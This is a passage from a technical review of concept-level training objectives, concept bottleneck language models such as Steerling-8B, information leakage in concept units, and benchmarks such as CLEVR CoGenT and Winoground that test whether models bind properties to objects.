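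To check whether the content of the synonym sets matters, Zheng and Shani trained models with randomised synonyms. Each target received the synonyms and weights of another target with the same number of synonyms, and the share of the word that actually occurred went to one of its concepts at random. They also tried "weighted" next-token training, which leaves out synonyms and puts the 0.6 on the observed word. About 0.15% of positions in the Llama training text have a concept target, so an observed word at one of them gets about 400 times the weight of any other word. The table shows results for the smallest Llama model. The knowledge score is the average accuracy on four sets of science questions, and the sentiment score is the average on nine tasks of classifying emotion, opinion or toxicity.

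| Training | Typical probability of synonyms | Perplexity on all text | Knowledge | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.22% | 17.9 | 58.0% | 56.2% |
| Randomised synonyms | 0.31% | 19.9 | 58.6% | 55.9% |
| Weighted next-token | 0.30% | 19.7 | 59.5% | 57.0% |
| Conceptizer | 0.46% | 19.3 | 59.2% | 57.1% |

Averaged over all nine models, Conceptizer scored 1.2 points higher than next-token training on the knowledge questions, and randomised synonyms scored 0.2 points higher. The right synonyms are clearly better than the wrong ones, but this does not show that they are better than none, because wrong synonyms can do harm by training the model to expect unrelated words. Zheng and Shani tested this with the weighted control, using the smallest model of each family and one training run each. Its knowledge and sentiment scores were within 0.6 points of Conceptizer's, sometimes above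 and sometimes below. The gains on these tasks may therefore come mostly from the extra weight on a few content words. The synonyms themselves raise the probability of alternative wordings, with a smaller increase in perplexity.

The benefits also depend on the choice of tasks. On a broader suite of 40 tests of text representations, next-token training had the best average score for five of the nine models, Conceptizer for three, and the original model for one.

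The randomised control had the lowest perplexity on content words in eight of the nine models, but Zheng and Shani traced this to how the measure handled words that the tokenizer splits into pieces. It covered only the first piece of each word, and common first pieces such as "un-" and "re-" belong to more than 400 concepts each, so almost any scrambled target raises their probability. When Zheng and Shani scored these split words as wholes in the smallest Llama model, the control's advantage over next-token training disappeared.

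### Pooling the probability of synonyms

*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, which Shani also co-wrote, uses a simpler loss without a fixed vocabulary. For each content word, the model being trained supplies its own 100 most likely next tokens. A filter then keeps up to ten that could replace the word, either because their internal vectors are similar to the word's or because an instruction-tuned version of the model selects them. If T is the set of these synonyms and the original word, the loss is

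L_pool = −log Σ_(t in T) p(t)

Suppose T contained "safety", "protection", "prevention" and "care" with the probabilities from the sun example. These sum to 66.4%, so the pooled loss is 0.59 bits, while the next-token loss on "safety" is 1.64 bits. The pooled loss depends only on the sum, so moving probability from "safety" to "protection" would not change it. A loss by Iyer and colleagues, which Zheng and Shani describe as a predecessor, averages the surprisal of each word in the set. The average here is 4.1 bits, mostly because "prevention" and "care" are unlikely, and this loss is lowest when all four words have the same probability.

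The paper combines the two losses at content words as (1 − λ) L_next-token + λ L_pool, so setting λ to 1 removes the next-token loss at those words. Content words make up about 24% of the tokens. The training set was small, with 8,000 passages of at most 256 tokens each. The nine models again had between one and eight billion parameters.

The main test used nine collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Concept training made the similarities between the models' vectors agree better with these ratings, and the agreement grew with λ. Several controls narrow down the cause:

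- With random synonym sets of the same size, agreement was best at λ = 0.25 and deteriorated as λ increased.
- Ordinary training on extra copies of the passages, with synonyms substituted for the content words, did less well than the pooled loss, so seeing more synonyms does not account for the whole gain.
- Next-token training with five times the weight on content words predicted those words better but agreed less with human ratings. The comparison used models with similar perplexity on all text.

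Overall perplexity was about 1 to 2 points higher than with next-token training. Accuracy improved on science questions but not on commonsense questions.

In the last control, weighted training fell short on sentence similarity, whereas in the similar control for Conceptizer it matched Conceptizer on knowledge and sentiment tasks. These results may not conflict, because the measures differ. A more serious discrepancy is that, on the same nine collections, Conceptizer agreed better with human similarity ratings than next-token training did in only three of its nine models. This could be because Conceptizer, unlike the method here, always keeps the next-token loss, holds the model close to its original predictions at other positions, and starts from instruction-tuned models. Until someone varies these one at a time, better sentence similarity looks like an effect of one training recipe rather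 than of synonym targets in general.

Applying the loss to one content word per passage worked about as well as applying it to every content word, and using a quarter of the passages worked nearly as well as using the full set. A model could hardly learn the synonyms of English from so few examples, and the synonyms came from its own predictions in any case. The training more likely changes how the final vectors represent similarities that the model had already learned.

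### A cup and a mug

Binding colours to objects can lower a model's concept loss, even though the synonym sets used as targets don't identify any object. After "the cube is", the target might be "red" and "scarlet" for one scene and "blue" and "azure" for another, so a model that tracks the cube's colour will do better. But tracking the colour already lowers the next-token loss, whose target also differs between the two scenes at that position. The synonyms add only that "scarlet" would do as well as "red", whichever object is being described.

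In some texts, the synonyms could work against binding. Suppose Anna pours tea into a cup, puts her pencils in a mug, and then drinks from the cup. If "mug" is in the synonym set for the last word, the pooled loss gives full credit for predicting the wrong vessel. Conceptizer's judge reads only the sentence containing the word, where "mug" would be a good replacement. Tests that use science questions or sentence-similarity ratings would not reveal such errors.

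Both methods also leave the network's structure unchanged, unlike models with a concept layer, such as Steerling-8B, which pass their predictions through labelled units.

### Concepts that nobody has named

Other researchers use "concept" for something a model learns without labels. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConceptLM, in which a concept summarises four consecutive tokens. The model averages their internal vectors, cuts the average into segments and compares each segment with 64 learned codes. With 12 segments, there are 64¹², or about 5 × 10²¹, possible combinations of codes.

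An added part of the network predicts the average for the next four tokens. Its prediction for each segment is a weighted mixture of the codes, and the prediction then feeds into the vectors from which the model predicts the tokens themselves. ConceptLM therefore still uses its concepts after training, whereas Conceptizer needs its vocabulary only during training. The objective is the sum of three losses with equal weight:

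L = L_next-token + L_next-concept + L_codes

The second term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual averages, and the third keeps the codes close to the averages they represent. Liu and colleagues removed these terms one at a time from a model with about 160 million parameters and measured its average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

| Losses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Next-token only | 39.6% |
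| Next-token and codes | 39.8% |
| Next-token and next-concept | 39.5% |
| All three | 40.3% |

An ordinary model with two extra layers, added to match the size of the concept part, scored 40.1%. When Liu and colleagues added the method to an existing Llama model with eight billion parameters, it averaged 47.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 47.5% for the same model after ordinary training on the same text. The gains were larger for models they trained from scratch, including 1.2 points for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

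The successor is much bigger, with 8.9 billion parameters, and was trained on 5.73 trillion tokens (Intern-NCP Team, 2026, *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*). It reached the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, an openly available model, after 51.3% of the tokens, and its average on later benchmarks was 2.45 points higher. But it also has more parameters than OLMo-3-7B and additional connections between layers. Compared with a baseline of its own size, it came close to the same training loss with 85% of the computation. That suggests a real but smaller saving, to which both the architecture and the training objective contribute.

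These codes have no names, so people cannot check whether the model assigned the right one. The codes can also fail to record which word goes with which. In the GPT-2 versions of ConceptLM, the concept part comes before the first layer, where each vector represents only a token and its position. If "red cube blue ball" and "blue cube red ball" each fill one group of four tokens, their averages are identical. The next-concept target is then the same for both phrases, and only the next-token loss can distinguish them. In the Llama and Pythia versions, one layer of attention comes first, so the averages can differ.

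CoCoMix, by Tack and colleagues, takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few learned features. According to Zheng and Shani, CoCoMix trains a language model to predict these features and mixes them into the language model's internal vectors. Human labels don't determine what the features represent, though researchers can try to interpret them afterwards.

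### Writing down the state of a story

Entity states are explicit about particular things. In SituationSupervision, the method of Li and colleagues, the targets are sentences such as "the door is locked" or "the key is in the chest". They tested it on two kinds of text:

- TextWorld produces transcripts of text adventures, in which a player unlocks doors and containers in search of an object. The model has to continue with an action. The game's simulator supplies the facts and also decides whether the action is possible, and the coherence score is the share of actions that are.
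- TRIP contains plausible and implausible five-sentence stories about everyday events. After each sentence the model has to write whether the story still makes sense. It gets credit for a story only if all of its answers match human judgments.

One TRIP story begins with Tom packing his gloves in his suitcase and checking it in at the airport. In the annotation, the gloves are in the suitcase and Tom has neither. The next sentence, in which he boards the plane without his gloves, is consistent with these states.

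Li and colleagues also developed a way to infer missing annotations. They add a model that predicts the next sentence T′ from a state S. For each unannotated text T, the system samples several candidate states and keeps the one with the highest value of

p(S | T) × p(T′ | S)

A good candidate state must be likely given the story so far and make the actual next sentence likely. If Tom boards without his gloves, a state in which he is wearing them scores badly. The system then trains on the chosen states and repeats the procedure. The table gives results for BART, a network with 139 million parameters, after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Each figure is an average over eight runs, with its standard error.

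| Training | TextWorld | TRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.4% ± 2.4 | 36.5% ± 3.5 |
| 500 annotated states | 80.5% ± 1.8 | 43.6% ± 1.0 |
| 500 annotated and 500 inferred states | 83.4% ± 1.4 | 43.6% ± 1.0 |
| 1,000 annotated states | 81.5% ± 1.5 | 43.0% ± 1.7 |

Li and colleagues summarise the gains as 4 to 11%, but only the lower part of this range comes from an auxiliary loss. The 11-point gain came from GPT-3, which they did not train but prompted with examples that included states. Having it write out the state before judging each sentence raised its score on TRIP from 59.5% to 70.7% in a single run. BART's 4-point gain on TextWorld is only about one and a half standard errors if the runs are independent, and most of it appeared when the inferred states were added. With text alone, BART needed 10,000 examples to reach a similar score of 83.6%. BART doesn't seem to have improved by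 repeating a few safe actions, since its sampled actions covered the same share of all possible actions as before.

The 7-point gain on TRIP is clearer, but some of it may come from GPT-3. Li and colleagues wrote states for 16 stories by hand and had GPT-3 generate the rest of the annotations in the training data, so BART may have picked up some of that far larger model's knowledge about things like suitcases and airports. TextWorld doesn't have this problem because its simulator supplies the facts.

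The choice of facts also mattered. Training on the full state of the TextWorld game gave a coherence of 78.0%, no better than training without states. Restricting the targets to facts that the player already knew and that could affect the next action gave 81.5%. The full state includes the contents of rooms that the transcript has not mentioned. A model cannot track a key it has never read about, so these targets train it to predict from co-occurrence, such as where keys usually are in these games.

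Facts that the text does reveal are a better test of binding. Suppose one transcript has a locked wooden chest and an open steel chest, and another has an open wooden chest and a locked steel chest. As with the cubes and balls, the objects and properties are the same in both, but the target sentences differ. A model could still get most of the facts right from co-occurrence if most wooden chests in the training games were locked. Li and colleagues measured whether the next action was possible, not whether the predicted facts were correct, so their results do not show how often the model attached the right property to the right chest.

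## What happens when predictions must pass through labelled concepts?

An auxiliary loss can teach a model about concepts or entities without making it use that knowledge to predict words. To make the model use that knowledge, designers can add a concept bottleneck, which is a layer of labelled units near the end of the network. They train each unit to match its label and make the output depend on the units. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has applied the idea to an eight-billion-parameter language model.

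### Concepts between the input and the answer

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020 for tasks such as identifying birds in photographs. One network, g, gives each concept a score, such as the probability that the bird has black wings. A second network, f, predicts the species from the scores alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

A user can read the scores to see what the prediction is based on. They can also correct a score and check whether the predicted species changes.

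Training needs a concept loss, which compares the scores with annotations, and a task loss, which compares the predicted species with the true one. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes three ways to combine them. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts, so f receives g's scores only when the model is in use. Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's scores. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses. Only joint training lets errors in the species prediction change how g computes the concept scores.

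### The three parts of Steerling-8B's hidden state

No list of concepts determines the next word of a text in the way that a bird's visible features may nearly determine its species. If we know only that a passage is about cookery and has an informal tone, thousands of next words are still possible. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) therefore has two channels in addition to its labelled concepts.

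The model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore randomly hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in each block in any order. Its labels come from Atlas, an automated system in which language models tagged text with more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics to tone and style. Each label applies to a chunk of text, and chunks in the pretraining data average about 110 tokens.

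The concept layer sits between the last layer of the network and the output matrix. At each position it divides the hidden state h, the vector that the network has computed there, into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = Σ k_i K_i, û = Σ u_j U_j, ε = h − k̂ − û

Here k_i is the activation of labelled, or "known", concept i, a number between 0 and 1, and K_i is a learned vector for that concept. The second part works in the same way for "unknown" concepts, which have no labels and are three times as numerous. The residual ε is whatever remains. The output matrix W has a row W_y for each token y, and the token's score before conversion to a probability, its logit, is

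ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Four losses train the model:

- The language loss scores the restored tokens, which the model predicts from h̄.
- The concept loss compares the known activations with the chunk's labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what would remain of h if the known activations agreed exactly with the labels.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts.

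The last two update only the component that computes the unknown concepts.

The residual makes the bottleneck weaker than its name suggests. Since ε is h minus the other two parts, the three add up to h. When the model uses the residual in full, its output is the same as if h went straight to the output matrix, and the equation only divides that output into contributions from the three parts. Training therefore has to push the model to use concepts. One way is dropout, which randomly blanks part of the residual and so makes the output less reliable if it depends heavily on the residual. The dropout rate is 10% in pretraining and 30% in the next stage.

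The earlier design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues tested removing the residual in smaller models, but kept it because the models lost too much capability without it.

### A label for the passage, not for the word

A chunk's label tells the model that a concept appears somewhere in the chunk but not where. The concept loss therefore combines the activations into the probability that the concept appears at least once. If p_t is the activation at token t, then

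P = 1 − ∏ (1 − p_t)

The loss is −log P when the chunk has the label and −log(1 − P) when it doesn't. Suppose a labelled chunk has 100 tokens and the activation is 0.02 at each of them. Then

P = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

and the loss is only 0.2 bits. A model that located the concept, with an activation of 0.87 at one token and zero at the others, would have exactly the same loss. In Steerling-8B the product covers only the hidden tokens, so with half the chunk hidden the activation would have to be about 0.04 to give the same result.

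The gradient doesn't favour locating the concept either. With natural logarithms, the upward push on the raw score behind p_t is

p_t (1 − P) / P

Tokens with equal activations get equal pushes, so an even spread stays even. A token with an activation of 0.2 gets ten times the push of one at 0.02, so the loss strengthens whatever preference the network already has, whether or not it is correct.

Chunks without the label supply the opposite pressure. The same activation of 0.02 throughout such a chunk would add 2.9 bits to the loss, so the model has to tell the two kinds of chunk apart, but it can do this by judging the topic of the whole passage. Some labels are also missing. Ismail and colleagues describe a missing label as "unknown" rather than "negative", but the published loss treats the concept as absent, and so penalises a correct activation for a concept that the annotator missed.

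"The cube is red and the ball is blue" has the same concept labels as "the cube is blue and the ball is red", so the concept loss can't reward a model for telling them apart, which binding requires. Early in pretraining, Guide Labs also replaced the model's known activations with the labels themselves, a technique called teacher forcing. Because the labels are the same throughout a chunk, the known part was identical after "the cube is" and after "the ball is", and the other two parts had to supply the difference between "red" and "blue". Once the model uses its own activations, the "red" concept can be stronger after "the cube is" if the layers below have computed the cube's colour. The language loss can reward this, as it would in a model without concepts.

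### The cost, and the share that passes through concepts

The figures for Steerling-8B are the company's own. To measure the effect of the concept layer, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer, across three orders of magnitude of compute. The concept library does not grow with the network, so the layer's share of the parameters falls from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to about 4% in Steerling-8B.

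They describe the layer as adding a small, fixed amount to the loss, but their fitted curves imply that the gap changes with scale. In the diffusion models, the best loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.053 without the layer and −0.072 with it. For next-token models, the powers are −0.060 and −0.070. If these trends continued, the models with the layer would eventually have the lower loss. The researchers attribute the steeper curves to their smallest concept models, to which the library adds far too many parameters. If they are right, the curves are a poor guide to the gap at large scale.

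They also used the small models to forecast a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and measured 2.72. This tests the forecast for one design, but doesn't compare Steerling-8B with an eight-billion-parameter model that lacks the layer. More direct evidence comes from Ismail and colleagues, who trained matched pairs of models with and without the layer at three smaller sizes. The two versions had almost the same learning curves on five benchmarks.

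Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Comparable open models range from 48.2% for Llama 2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B, and LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model without a concept layer, scores 61.8%. Guide Labs estimates that these models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. They also learned from different data, so the scores can't isolate the effect of the concepts.

To measure how much of a prediction passes through concepts, the researchers compare the sizes of the three terms in the logit:

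Concept contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The table gives this measure and two others after each stage of training. A language model assesses alignment by judging whether the tokens that a concept most strongly promotes fit its label.

| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
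| Alignment with labels, out of 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

The contribution of 0.876 counts known and unknown concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of the output depends on concepts with labels. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to fill whatever gap the known part leaves, so the combined share could be high even if the labels were wrong. Training with shuffled labels would show how much of that share depends on the labels' content.

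Even a high share for labelled concepts could mislead, because a word's probability depends on how its logit compares with those of other words. Suppose that after "the cube is", labelled colour concepts add 4 to the logits of both "red" and "blue", and unknown concepts add nothing. The residual adds 1 to "red" and subtracts 1 from "blue". Measured by absolute size, labelled concepts make up 80% of the contributions to either word's logit. But adding 4 to both logits doesn't change the words' relative probability, so the residual alone makes "red" about seven times as likely as "blue".

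The independence figures are less encouraging than the other two. The researchers report that Steerling-8B did better than the forecast of 2.16 from compute alone. A second forecast, which treated parameter count and amount of data separately and fitted the small models more closely, was 0.62. After instruction tuning, the loss was worse than either forecast.

### When a unit carries more than its label

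A concept unit's label describes what its designers wanted it to represent, and leakage is any other information the unit carries. In the world of cubes and balls, suppose the two scenes are equally common and one concept unit gives the probability that the scene contains something red. The right answer is always yes, but the unit gives 0.99 when the red object is the cube and 0.95 when it is the ball. If we round the score, the unit appears perfectly accurate. But the second network can determine the cube's colour by checking whether the score is above 0.97, so the unit carries binding information even though its label covers only the presence of red.

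Joint training favours this arrangement. Giving 0.99 every time would give a concept loss of 0.015 bits per scene, while switching between 0.99 and 0.95 gives 0.044 bits on average. Switching therefore adds about 0.03 bits of concept loss, but it lets the loss on the cube's colour fall from 1 bit to almost nothing. The arrangement also makes intervention fail. If a user sets the score to its correct value of 1, the signal disappears, and the model predicts "red" for every scene and is right half the time.

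Researchers noticed such problems soon after the design appeared. As Espinosa Zarlenga recounts, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) traced which parts of an image affected each concept score and found that accurate scores could depend on features unrelated to the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that graded scores let the second network use information about other concepts or the final answer. Havasi and colleagues (2022) attributed leakage partly to entangled concepts and added a side channel so extra information could bypass the labelled units. According to Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Raman and colleagues later covered the part of an image that showed a concept, and the models still gave that concept a score. A model can do this by learning which features usually occur together.

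Sinha and Zhang write that the study by Mahinpei and colleagues found more leakage from yes-or-no concepts than from graded ones, but Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, write that it found less. The second account is more plausible, because rounding a score to 0 or 1 can only discard information. In the example with the cubes, rounding removes the leak completely.

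Makonnen and colleagues propose to measure leakage as the information that the scores ĉ give about the answer y beyond what the true concepts c already give:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

In the example, the true concepts are the same in both scenes, so the first term is 1 bit. The scores reveal the answer, so the second term is zero and the leakage is 1 bit. Neither term is directly available with real data, so the researchers train one classifier to predict y from the true concepts and another to predict y from the true concepts and the scores together. The difference between the two classifiers' losses estimates the leakage.

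The method was tested mainly on artificial data, which let the researchers vary how much extra information entered the scores. The leakage estimates mostly rose and fell as they should, and were most reliable with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. A few estimates were negative, although true leakage can't be. The measure also depends on how well each classifier learns. If the second classifier misses a subtle signal, such as the gap between 0.95 and 0.99, the estimate will be too low.

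### Whether leakage does harm

Most researchers have treated leakage as a defect, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of it is necessary because the available concepts rarely contain everything a task requires. For example, if nobody has labelled scales, a model limited to the labelled concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles.

The main evidence comes from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. With only 22 concepts, an independently trained model identified the species 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as accurate. Its training included an intervention loss, which is the task loss after the true concepts have replaced all the predicted ones:

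L_int = average loss of f when ĉ = c

This loss teaches the second network to respond sensibly to the true concepts while still drawing on the unlabelled units. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five most heavily weighted units for each species. The hybrid model shared 4.3 of the five with the independent model, about the same overlap as between two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the intervention loss, the overlap was 2.0. In another test, an ordinary network had no concept loss, but some of its units were replaced with true concept values during training in the same way. The units came to track those concepts fairly well, even though the labels entered training only through these interventions.

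Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" when two conditions hold. The representation must retain all the information about the answer that the labelled concepts lack, and the information that belongs to a concept must sit in the component that an intervention changes. By that standard, the hybrid model's extra units need not be a problem. The leaking score in the cube example is not benign, because intervening on it erases the information that the labels lack.

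In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that these conditions are not enough. Correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even when the second condition holds exactly and the first is arbitrarily close to holding. This happens because the second network learns from particular combinations of predicted concepts and unlabelled information. A correction changes only the concepts, so it can create a combination that the network handles badly.

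In practice, a user will usually correct a few concepts and leave the rest. Verghese and colleagues tested this on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 slightly improved predictions on average. But in 91% of the orders, there was some point along the way at which the predictions were worse than with no corrections. The researchers then added a second loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

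L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51%, and the average size of the worst harm fell by 93%. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. The harms were small in absolute terms, but they occurred even when users gave only true information.

### Keeping information in its place

Independent training removes the incentive for leakage most directly, since the task loss doesn't affect the concept scores and the second network never learns to use their quirks. On the bird task with 22 concepts, it was about 26 points less accurate than the hybrid model. Guide Labs used teacher forcing for a similar purpose but phased it out. The labels replaced the known activations all the time at first, half the time by the end of pretraining, and never by the end of the next stage. The language loss could then shape the activations freely,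 including in ways that their labels don't describe.

The independence loss addresses a different problem, duplication between the known and unknown parts. It updates only the unknown part, so it can't remove extra information from a labelled unit. It also misses some duplication because it measures only correlation. If a known activation is equally often 0, ½ or 1, and an unknown unit is active only when the known activation is ½, their correlation is zero even though the unknown unit contains information about the known one. Madsen and colleagues argue that linear independence is enough for their attributions because the two parts are added together and passed through a linear output layer. That standard is reasonable for dividing a logit into shares, but it doesn't guarantee that each part contains different information.

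A third approach is adversarial training, which Sun and colleagues use in concept bottleneck large language models, or CB-LLMs (2025). The version that generates text has unlabelled units alongside its concept units. If the unlabelled units also encode whether a review is positive, changing the "positive" concept may have no effect on what the model writes. The researchers therefore train a classifier to detect the concepts from the unlabelled units, and train those units to make the classifier fail. This can detect relationships that a correlation misses, if the classifier can learn them. Like the independence loss, it discourages the model from bypassing the concept units, but it doesn't stop those units from carrying extra information.

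This approach would be difficult to scale. Madsen and colleagues point out that the concept sets in CB-LLMs cover narrow areas such as sentiment and news topics, whereas a general model would need a classifier for tens of thousands of concepts. Removing all concept information from the unlabelled units could also interfere with binding. An unlabelled unit that records "the cube is red" reveals that something is red, so the training would tend to erase that record. The model would have to store the link in a form that doesn't reveal the colour, such as "the first colour belongs to the cube", or store it in the labelled units.

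### Exact contributions to the output

A more basic objection is that training a layer to match labels may produce activations that look right without driving the output. A probe can find information in a model that the model ignores, and a concept unit might do no more than satisfy its own loss. Madsen and colleagues reply that their concept units lie on the path to the output. The contribution of concept i to the logit of token y is exactly

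k_i (K_i·W_y)

If a concept's activation is 0.5 and the dot product of its vector with the row for "red" is 6, the concept adds 3 to the logit for "red". Setting the activation to zero, with everything else unchanged, lowers that logit by exactly 3, an effect that an ordinary probe does not guarantee.

However, the guarantee covers only the last step. In Steerling-8B, the arithmetic would be just as exact if the concept activations were random, because the residual would make up the difference. "Everything else unchanged" must also include the residual, because if the model recalculated it after the change, it would add the missing 3 points back. Evidence that the concepts have a useful role must therefore come from the size of the residual, the fit between concepts and words, and the effects of interventions.

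Guide Labs added a concept's vector to the hidden states as the model wrote. A language model then rated how strongly the concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. After pretraining, the average score was 1.07, compared with 0.03 without the intervention, but the text became less fluent. About a third of the concepts never became active at any intervention strength, a failure Guide Labs associates with rarer concepts. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to these additions, using about 400 million tokens with labels for individual words. The final mid-trained model scored 1.25, though it had also had much other training. These results show that the concept vectors can influence what the model writes, but they are weaker evidence about its ordinary predictions because the model had been trained to respond to the intervention.

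A unit's label can also be inaccurate even when its contribution is calculated exactly. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a "sports" unit that also carries information about gender. The formula correctly predicts the effect of changing the unit, but a reader who sees only the label will misunderstand why. The same applies to the unit that distinguished a red cube from a red ball, which its label didn't show.

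Finally, the formula gives a concept's contribution but doesn't explain why the concept became active. If "red" adds 3 points after "the cube is", the layers below may have derived this cube's colour from the description, or they may have activated "red" because most cubes in the training data were red.

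## Which held-out examples separate binding from co-occurrence?

A model that works out an object's colour from the scene and one that assumes it from training give different answers only when the scene departs from the usual pattern. Several benchmarks contain such scenes or captions, but a model can do well on each of them without binding.

### Combinations missing from training

*CLEVR* (2016) introduced computer-generated pictures of simple solids, with questions such as what colour a particular object is. Its Compositional Generalization Test, or CoGenT, withholds some combinations of colour and shape. In condition A, every cube is grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. In condition B, the two shapes swap palettes. Spheres have all eight colours in both conditions. A model trains on condition A and then answers questions about condition B.

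If a picture contains one cube and one cylinder, a model in condition A could name the cube's colour from just a list of the colours present, because only one of them belongs to the cube palette. In condition B, the same rule always picks the cylinder's colour, so accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. A model that binds each colour to its object would do equally well in both conditions. The real pictures contain more objects, including spheres, so scores can fall between these limits.

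In the original experiments, a network with attention over the image dropped from 85% to 51% on the colours of cubes and cylinders, but did about as well as before on spheres. Guessing among eight colours would give 12.5%, so the network sometimes identified the right colour from the image despite its training. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) reports a smaller drop, from 97.35% to 83.50%, but across the whole test, including questions that the change of palette doesn't affect. The size of the drop also depends on the task. When models had to find the object that a phrase describes, *CLEVR-Ref+* (2019) found a very small drop for models that draw boxes and a larger one for models that trace outlines.

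A model could also score low in condition B because it learned the wrong meaning for a colour word. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) notes that if a model never sees a red cube, its training gives it no reason to treat "red" as a colour and not a shape. Condition A includes red spheres, so "red" can't mean "cylinder", but it could still mean "red and curved". A model that learned this meaning would fail on red cubes even if it attached every property to the right object. The paper's model learned the new combinations after further training on about 10,000 questions and 1,000 images.

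The test works only if the researchers control the model's training data. Today's large vision-language models are trained on images from across the web, where cubes and cylinders come in every colour, so condition B contains no new combinations of shape and colour for them.

### The same words in a different order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 examples, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". Four expert annotators chose the photographs so that each caption matches one of them. A model gives each pairing of caption C and image I a score s(C, I), and these scores determine three results.

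| Result | Conditions | Chance | People | CLIP | VinVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text score | s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁) | 25% | 89.5% | 30.8% | 37.8% |
| Image score | s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀) | 25% | 88.5% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Group score | All four of the above | 16.7% | 85.5% | 8.0% | 14.5% |

VinVL had the highest group score of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested, and it was still below chance.

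A model that assigns the four scores at random has a 1/6 chance of passing the group test. It passes only when the two correct pairings get the two highest scores, and there are six ways to choose two pairings out of four. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) gives the chance as about 6.3%, which is the 25% chance of passing the text test multiplied by the 25% chance of passing the image test. Multiplying them is wrong here because the two results aren't independent, since both tests use the same four scores. A random model that passes the text test also passes the image test two times out of three.

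A model that relies only on association can score below chance. If it ignores word order, it gives both captions the same score for any image, so it can't meet the strict inequalities and scores zero on all three measures. If word order has a small, random effect, but the words as a whole suit one photograph much better than the other, the text and image scores differ. The text score compares captions for the same photograph, so the difference between photographs cancels out and the result is 25%. The image score compares photographs for the same caption, so the better-suited photograph scores higher with both captions and the result is close to 0%. This would explain why every model in the original study had a higher text score than image score, which Thrush and colleagues left unexplained.

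A model that binds concepts should score about as well as people, but it could fall short for reasons other than a failure to bind. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual or barely grammatical captions. A few examples are too easy. On the 26 examples whose swaps involve both objects and relations, CLIP's text score was 80.8%, slightly above the human score of 76.9%. These examples include "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", where the words change form, so a model can match the captions to pictures without using word order.

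### Newer models and an easier way of scoring

Models trained mainly to match images with captions have made little progress on Winoground. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports group scores of 10.75% for SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP-style models, and 13.25% for its largest version. Generative models do far better. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) obtained 69.75% from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. With 400 examples, the standard error is about 2.3 points, so sampling error does not explain the gap to the human score. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but Zhu and colleagues could not test GPT-5 in the same way because they could not get the probabilities that their scoring requires.

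They also argue that the group score underestimates what models know, and propose to count an example as correct if

s(C₀, I₀) + s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁) + s(C₁, I₀)

A general preference for one photograph adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out. On this measure, a small version of the original SigLIP scores 67% instead of 10.25%, and GPT-4.1 scores 91.38% instead of 69.75%. But the chance level also rises, from 1/6 to 1/2, so SigLIP's 67% is about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score, and GPT-4.1's 91.38% is 83% of the way.

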